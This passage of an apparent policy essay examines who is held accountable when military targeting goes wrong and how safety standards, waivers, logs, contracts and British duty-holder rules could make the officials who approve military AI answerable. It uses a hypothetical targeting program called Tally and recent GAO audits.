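In 1990 the Navy gave the captain of the *Vincennes* a medal for his time in command. The victims' families were eventually paid because Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The settlement gave $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The larger sum was 50 times what the Pentagon paid for a death in Kunduz, where no government pursued a claim for the families.

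Of the three cases, Kunduz led to the most disciplinary action, and it also involved an equipment failure. The gunship had taken off early, before the crew received a full briefing, and its communications system failed, so headquarters could not send updates. When the coordinates of the intended target led to an empty field, the crew chose the nearby building that seemed to match the description. The military said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. The penalties ranged from counselling to removal from command. As far as is publicly known, all 16 people disciplined had a part in the strike itself, and none was responsible for buying or maintaining the equipment that failed.

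After the Kabul strike, the Air Force's inspector general reviewed the drone video and saw that a child was at the site about two minutes before the launch. The people conducting the strike had not noticed the child. The inspector general found no violation of law and left discipline to commanders, who recommended none. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their recommendation.

### The unfinished inquiry into Minab

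*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation within two weeks of the strike, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT said the delay since then arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. This explanation is reasonable, since the strike may have begun with an old label in a database, and it suggests that the inquiry may reach people who had no part in launching the missile.

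The investigation into the strike has had no public outcome so far. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) noted that the administration had not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and 24 other senators wrote to Hegseth in July, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Long-Awaited Report On U.S. Bombing* (2026). Their letter, published by Senator Schiff's office, asks for the complete investigation, a version suitable for the public, and a plan to prevent a repeat. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings.

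The Pentagon had still not published them in late October, and nobody is publicly known to have been disciplined. It sometimes acknowledges civilian deaths without waiting long for the causes to be established. *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, cites the Pentagon's count of 153 civilians killed by three strikes in Yemen in 2025, though Reed complains that the Pentagon's report was months late too. An inquiry also requires the military to accept that it may have been responsible. On the day of the Minab strike, a missile killed at least 21 people at a sports hall in Lamerd, also in southern Iran. Central Command blamed Iran, but investigations by the *New York Times* and BBC Verify concluded that the missile was American.

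### Sanctions for people who buy and approve

There appears to be no public case in which the Pentagon punished an official for approving a weapon, buying it or waiving its review after it killed the wrong people. Minor penalties often stay private, and a poor evaluation can end a career without anyone outside noticing. But the publicly known punishments of American procurement officials are mostly for dishonesty or for mismanaging money:

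- In 1990 the Navy removed the programme manager of the A-12 attack aircraft and pushed a vice admiral into early retirement, because they had not reported how late and over budget it was.
- In 2001 the Marine Corps reprimanded the commander of an Osprey squadron who had told mechanics to falsify maintenance records while the Pentagon was deciding on full production. Two Osprey crashes had killed 23 Marines the year before.
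- In 2004 a judge sent Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer, to prison for nine months. She had negotiated a job with Boeing while handling its contracts.

An official who honestly but unwisely waives Tally's test does not resemble any of these people.

Two British cases come closer. In June 1994 an RAF Chinook helicopter flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. The RAF had put this version into service despite military testers' serious doubts about its engine-control software. The testers had stopped their own trial flights the day before the crash. In 1995 two air marshals nevertheless found the dead pilots grossly negligent, a verdict the government did not withdraw until 2011. The cause of the crash remains unknown, and the software may have had nothing to do with it. Nobody seems to have been disciplined for approving the aircraft for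 service.

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the review and traced the causes back through decades of design changes to a careless safety case, the aviation equivalent of an assurance case. In 2009 he publicly named and criticised ten people at the Ministry of Defence, BAE Systems and the research company QinetiQ. No prosecution is known to have followed, but the ten had to explain themselves and are still publicly associated with the failure. The review is probably the best example of an inquiry that held to account the people who signed for a system as well as those who used it.

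American inquiries rarely reach the officials who bought and tested a weapon, partly because a strike is usually investigated by a commander in the operational chain, who has no authority over them. The Secretary of Defense has that authority and can act without a court. In 2008 Robert Gates removed the Air Force's civilian secretary and its top general over lapses in the handling of nuclear weapons, although nobody had died. A Secretary who ordered the safety waivers himself would have less reason to remove officials over a failure that followed.

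### The defence of these immunities

If a Patriot crew has a minute to decide whether to fire, few people would want it to spend any of that time thinking about a lawsuit. The judges in *Koohi* similarly said the law should not make troops more cautious in battle than their commanders want. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hencely*, Fluor planned to blame the military, which had cleared the bomber to work on the base despite his Taliban past. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, worried that a jury might have to judge that decision and that lawyers might cross-examine commanders and demand sensitive documents. He thought Hencely deserved the country's full support but that a lawsuit under state law was the wrong way to provide it.

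This argument is weaker for procurement, because a member of the Barrier Removal Board has weeks to think and is not under fire. It still has some force, because a judge deciding whether she was careless in waiving Tally's test would have to weigh the chance of a failure against the lives that earlier fielding might have saved. That is difficult even for officials with access to the classified evidence.

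The case for protecting suppliers from lawsuits is mostly financial. In *Boyle*, the court expected manufacturers facing lawsuits over government designs to refuse the work or raise their prices, leaving taxpayers to pay. The danger may be greater for AI because the Pentagon wants to buy from young companies that a single large verdict could bankrupt. But a company can already protect itself by building what the government specified and disclosing the dangers it knows about, so broader immunity would mainly help companies that had not done this.

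## Ways to keep responsibility clear, and whether they are used

Courts rarely hold the people who buy and approve weapons accountable, so an inquiry into a failure depends heavily on what those people wrote down beforehand. An official who signed a statement that a program will sometimes mistake clinics for command posts can't claim later that nobody knew. Armed forces already have several ways to create such records, most of them older than military AI, but officials can often avoid using them.

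### A signature for each known hazard

MIL-STD-882, a Pentagon safety standard that dates from 1969, sets out how officials should assess and accept risks. The 2012 edition is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*. The current version is the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which revises that edition.

Engineers enter each hazard in a database that both the government and the contractor can read. They rate how bad an accident could be and how likely it is, then look up the pair of ratings in a table rather than multiplying them. "Catastrophic" covers any accident that could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and "critical" covers those that could put three people in hospital or leave someone with a permanent partial disability. A "marginal" accident could make someone miss a day of work, and a "negligible" one would do less harm.

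| Probability during the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (likely to happen often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (will happen several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (likely to happen at some point) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (unlikely but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
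| Improbable (may never happen) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), the level of a risk determines who can accept it. The programme manager can accept low and medium risks. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, must sign for serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official must sign for high risks. Someone of comparable rank who represents the troops must also formally agree to any serious or high risk. Hegseth's November 2025 reorganisation replaces programme executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives", who would presumably sign for serious risks instead.

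Suppose Tally, the hypothetical targeting program, assesses 5,000 protected buildings while one brigade uses it. It mislabels 1% of them, or 50, as military. The targeting officer approves 30% of these mistakes, or 15, and the artillery fires at 20% of those, so the brigade hits three protected buildings. Such a strike could kill people, so its severity is "catastrophic". It "will occur several times", so its probability is rated at least "probable". Together, these ratings make the risk high, so the Assistant Secretary of the Army for Acquisition, Logistics and Technology has to sign for it or refuse to field Tally.

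The engineers could also divide the three strikes by the 5,000 buildings, which gives a probability of 0.06%. The example figures in the standard's appendix class a probability between one in a million and one in 1,000 as remote. This lowers the risk to "serious", so a less senior official can sign off on it, even though the number of dead patients would be the same. The standard requires each programme to document how it defined its probabilities, so an investigator could at least find out how the engineers had reached this figure.

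The matrix is strict about deaths if engineers measure probability over the program's whole life. If the Army added software that blocked fire on listed hospitals and prevented 99% of these strikes, the expected number would fall from three to 0.03, but the risk would still be rated high. The expected number would have to fall below 0.001, a 3,000-fold improvement, before the rating dropped to serious. A hazard that could kill somebody can never count as low risk, and training or warnings can't make a hazard count as eliminated. Telling officers to check every ranking may reduce the risk, but somebody still has to sign for the remaining risk.

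### The extra rules for software

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will break from how often similar pumps have broken. They have no comparable history for a new program, so the standard also requires them to assess how much control the software has over something dangerous. The more control it has and the worse the possible accident, the more checking it needs. The table shows how the rules apply to Tally, whose mistakes could kill people.

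| How the Army uses Tally | Control category | Required checks | Risk level if the checks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives officers information that they need not act on | Influential | Analysis of requirements and overall structure; in-depth safety tests | Medium |
| Ranks targets, with several independent checks before anyone fires | Redundant fault tolerant | The same, plus analysis of the detailed design | Serious |
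| Directs drones unless an officer objects within 30 seconds | Semi-autonomous | The same, plus analysis of the code | High |

These categories differ from those in Directive 3000.09, which would treat the drone version of Tally as autonomous.

The last column makes the standard especially useful when officials want to skip tests. If the programme leaves out required checks, the gap becomes a risk that an official of the right rank must accept. But that rank depends on the system's category, and an enthusiastic programme manager could argue that Tally is only "influential" because no gun fires until an officer approves a target. The missing tests would then be a medium risk, which the manager could accept himself.

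The required checks also suit ordinary code better than AI. A trained model's behaviour comes mostly from millions or billions of numbers learned from data, so reading its code reveals little about which buildings it will mislabel. A 2023 presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association, noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI. In slides that NDIA published in 2024, the Pentagon counted 62 gaps in the standard and planned two new editions. The 2012 edition, as revised in 2023, was still in use in May 2026, when the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026) set safety rules for one of its test complexes.

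Some safety offices have tried to adapt without waiting for a new edition. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes work at the Army's aviation and missile command to change its risk assessments for AI software that troops need quickly.

An official can weaken or avoid the process in several ways:

- The standard binds a contractor only if the contract includes it, and a prototype agreement may leave it out.
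- A service may approve its own version of the matrix. The U.S. Air Force supplement relabels the standard's medium risk as low and lets a squadron commander or director sign for it.
- A "mishap" means unintentional harm. The deaths at the clinic would seem to qualify, but a programme could argue that the guns fired as intended and that choosing targets is a matter for military lawyers.
- The Pentagon wrote these rules itself, so the Barrier Removal Board can probably waive them.

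Updates can also invalidate a risk acceptance. A 2012 presentation published by NDIA explains that an acceptance is valid only for a particular configuration and operating environment. If Tally's vendor replaces the model every three months, the assistant secretary's signature lapses four times a year. Each time, somebody has to notice, estimate the new risk and ask for another signature.

### Telling Congress about a waiver

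Risk acceptance creates a record inside the Pentagon. Since December 2025, the Secretary of Defense has also had to tell Congress about waivers under Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires him to send the defence committees a written notice within 30 days after each waiver. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but can include a classified annex.

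A Secretary who has to defend a decision in writing may well think harder before making it, and a member of Congress who sees the same reason in five notices can ask why the need is always urgent. But troops could use the weapon for a month before Congress learns of the waiver. The law does not let the committees block the waiver, and it does not require the Secretary to publish the notice. No one appears to have published a count of the notices.

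The law's narrow scope is a bigger weakness. The Secretary need not report a decision that a weapon is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt from senior review, or a skipped test of Tally if the Army treats Tally as ordinary software. If the Barrier Removal Board excused an autonomous weapon from the directive's testing rules, lawyers could disagree about whether that was a waiver "under" the directive and had to be reported. The law also covers waivers under any successor to the directive, but if a successor dropped the senior review, there would be no waiver of it to report.

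Congress may also fail to read what it receives. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of reports the Pentagon must send Congress rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said that AI could draft one in five hours instead of 200. But drafting with AI could weaken a report as a check on its author, because an official who spends weeks explaining a decision may discover that the explanation is poor.

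The same section of the act adds legal reviews to the yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act's cross-service team on AI models must develop a common way to assess them by June 2027 and use it on major systems by January 2028, but the Pentagon had not set up the team by August.

The Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 could close one gap in the notice law by making the senior review a statutory requirement. The Pentagon could not then avoid reporting waivers by deleting the review. The House and Senate versions differ on this, and the two chambers usually agree on a final text in December.

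### Waivers that expire

The notice law requires notices to state how long a waiver will last but sets no maximum. If a waiver has no expiry date and everyone forgets about the missing test, troops go on using the untested program. An expiry date would require them to stop until somebody runs the test or signs a new waiver.

The Army already does something similar for ordinary equipment. It can grant a "conditional" release to a vehicle or radio that has not met every requirement, with a plan for fixing each shortfall. For Tally, the Barrier Removal Board could postpone the operational test for 90 days, name the person who must run the test, and limit the program to open country in the meantime.

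Officials can defeat an expiry date by renewing the waiver automatically, though requiring a more senior signature for each renewal would make this harder. They can also choose a period that is too long for software. The U.S. Air Force supplement requires a review every three years or whenever somebody modifies the equipment. A vendor that releases a model every three months would produce 12 versions in three years, so almost all the protection would come from the rule on modifications.

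### Records of use and of mistakes

After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, investigators could compare the crew's memories with tapes from the ship's combat system. Crew members remembered the aircraft descending towards them, but the tapes showed it climbing. Without the tapes, the Navy might have spent years arguing about whether the equipment had failed.

A similar log for Tally would record the model version, the images it used, its ranking, the officer's decision and the time of each step. If an officer approved 240 targets in 40 minutes, an investigator could see that he had spent an average of 10 seconds on each. Under the Pentagon's AI principles, systems should be traceable and their methods auditable, but no general American law seems to require military AI programs to keep such a log.

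A log can also distort an inquiry. It would record every click by the officer but nothing about the official who waived the test, which would make the officer even easier to blame. The Army could correct this by attaching each version's test results, waivers and risk acceptances to the log. It would also need to keep a copy of each old model, because investigators can't rerun a decision on software that the vendor has deleted.

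Incident reports depend on people recognising that something went wrong. The American armed forces have long used them to investigate accidents, and their safety investigators can promise witnesses that the military won't use what they say to punish anyone. This encourages people to talk, but a separate inquiry then has to decide who should answer for the accident. Neither inquiry will begin if an officer rejects a bad ranking and moves on to the next target without reporting it.

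In the brigade example, Tally mislabels 50 protected buildings and the artillery hits three. If soldiers report only the strikes, the Army hears about 6% of the program's mistakes. The other 47 would be just as useful to the engineers, and they involve no deaths. Better reporting would also improve the risk matrix, because engineers could base their probabilities on recorded mistakes instead of guesses.

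### What a contract can add

A warranty records what the seller promised. The standard federal terms for commercial products include a promise that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract. That promise covers much less if the contract calls Tally "decision-support software" than if it says that trained officers will use Tally over towns to distinguish military buildings from protected ones.

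A waived test can also weaken the warranty. Under the same terms, the government has to complain about a defect within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have. If the Army cancelled the test that would have revealed the fault, the vendor can argue that the Army should have known about it months earlier. The terms also normally exclude consequential losses, so the Army might recover the price of the software but not what it paid the families of the dead. A better contract would set a maximum error rate, require the vendor to fix any version that exceeded it, and specify that waiving a government test does not waive the warranty.

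An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. In weapons contracts, the government often makes this promise to the company under a 1958 law that covers unusually hazardous work. This can persuade a small company to take on a useful project that might otherwise bankrupt it. It also gives the company less reason to look for faults, although the protection does not cover wilful misconduct by its senior managers. To encourage the company to stay careful, an army could leave it responsible for losses up to a fixed amount.

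Rights to test data may matter more than either promise, because they help the buyer before anyone is hurt. The Pentagon usually receives broad rights to technical data that it paid a company to develop, but AI companies pay for most tests of their commercial models themselves. The Army will therefore see the results only if its contract requires them. If a contract includes the Pentagon's safety standard, the government can use the hazard database, and the studies and test data behind it, for any government purpose. An Army programme could then warn the Navy about a fault in a shared model without asking the vendor.

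Offices do not reliably share what they learn about these terms. In April 2026, GAO found that the Pentagon and other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* notes that this makes it harder to reuse good contract terms and improve testing. One Army office could negotiate a good clause on error rates, and another office buying from the same vendor might not learn about it.

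### Outside auditors for AI companies

Reuters reported this month that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

The publicly known terms cover how the companies control their own work but do not appear to cover how armed forces use the models. An auditor might find that a company had hidden a fault from all its customers, including the Pentagon. But the auditor could not judge from the company's records alone whether a brigade used the model in the right conditions or whether a board should have waived a test. Palantir and Anduril, which build military software on such models, are not among the six.

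### Britain's named officers

Britain has gone further than the United States in naming people to oversee military AI. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules for making AI dependable. Each part of the ministry had to nominate a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and 17 organisations have done so, including the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force and the nuclear weapons establishment. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes their first year.

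Each officer signs a yearly statement about how the organisation governs AI, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The officer must ensure the organisation has suitable processes, trains its staff and gives them a way to raise concerns. If the AI is novel, high-risk or contentious, very senior officials or even a minister may have to approve its use.

The named officers do not answer for particular systems. They do not test or certify AI, and they are not responsible for its "system-level assurance" or its use in operations. If a British version of Tally struck a clinic, the Army's officer would have to say whether the Army had a process for assessing AI, and somebody else would have to explain why Tally had passed it. Naming these officers is still useful, because an organisation with no working process could not blame the failure on a single careless engineer.

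British military aviation has a stronger arrangement. After the inquiry into the 2006 Nimrod fire, the ministry made named "duty holders" personally answerable for risks to life from the aircraft they oversee. A duty holder has to decide whether the risk is tolerable and can stop the flying if it isn't. An equivalent duty holder for AI would be personally answerable for the risk from Tally itself and have the power to switch it off.

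The UK Ministry of Defence reports that all the officers, in their statements, identified a shortage of qualified people as the most significant difficulty. Some organisations lacked the skills to be "intelligent customers", and several wanted more consistent contract terms. The ministry was reporting on its own work, and its emphasis on "momentum" could lead readers to miss these problems. It published only a summary of the 17 statements, so outsiders cannot compare one organisation's evidence with another's.

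### What two reviews of the Pentagon found

The Pentagon has struggled to settle who is in charge of its AI policy. The DoD Inspector General (2024) interviewed officials and reviewed documents to examine the AI office's work on strategy and policy from January 2023 to June 2024. It found that a directive setting out the office's powers, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. More than 60 official documents were still formally assigned to the four organisations that had merged to form the office, and the new drafts would incorporate or cancel only six of them.

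This led the AI office and the Pentagon's chief information officer to disagree about which of them covered the cloud services that run AI. The AI office was responsible for "digital infrastructure" and the chief information officer for information systems. If such a service had failed, each could reasonably have said the other was responsible. The AI office neither accepted nor rejected the inspectors' recommendations, but it conceded that the Pentagon might not be getting the full benefit of AI. It had finished an implementation plan by the time the DoD Inspector General published the review.

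The directive now exists, according to GAO's October 2026 audit of the Pentagon's responsible AI work. But the AI office's name and reporting line have since changed, so some documents are probably out of date again.

The audit's main subject was a 2022 plan that divided responsible AI into 64 tasks and assigned them to offices across the Pentagon. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that 29 of the tasks were unfinished by April 2026. The division that supports the work had filled only three of its 10 posts by February, and AI office officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during the office's reorganisation. They told GAO that the division's job included both rigorously testing AI and removing policy barriers to its use. Three people would find it hard to do both for 378 uses of AI.

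The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during this gap, officials in four parts of the Pentagon ran into problems that meetings could have helped with. Air Force officials setting up their own oversight, for example, had trouble learning what other services did. The council has met again since but still has no charter setting how often it must meet or who is responsible for what. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write one and to address the staff shortage, but gave no completion date.

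These figures cover the whole division and the whole plan, so they are fairly solid evidence that the Pentagon has not finished building its own safeguards. They do not measure how well it did the 35 completed tasks, each of which might have produced a useful test method or a document that nobody reads.

GAO also surveyed officials in 10 parts of the Pentagon, each about one AI project. Their answers were mixed:

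| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did any of its requirements match the Pentagon's responsible AI principles? | Four said that none did |
| Would somebody continuously monitor its outputs after fielding? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes; four said no |
| Did guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | Nine had taken this step |

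The projects of the four officials whose requirements did not match the principles may still have been safe, since a requirement can reduce a danger without using the Pentagon's vocabulary. It is more worrying that three officials did not know about monitoring, because monitoring is unlikely to work if the people running a project don't know whether it will happen. Some obstacles were practical. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said the responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

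The ten projects show that these gaps exist, but not how common they are. GAO did not choose the projects at random, and warned that the results do not apply to the rest of the Pentagon. Even a random sample of ten would be too small for a precise estimate. If four of the ten had no matching requirements, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be 12% to 74%, or about 46 to 279 of 378 projects. The survey also ended in August 2025, five months before Hegseth's AI strategy, so it cannot show whether faster fielding has widened the gaps.
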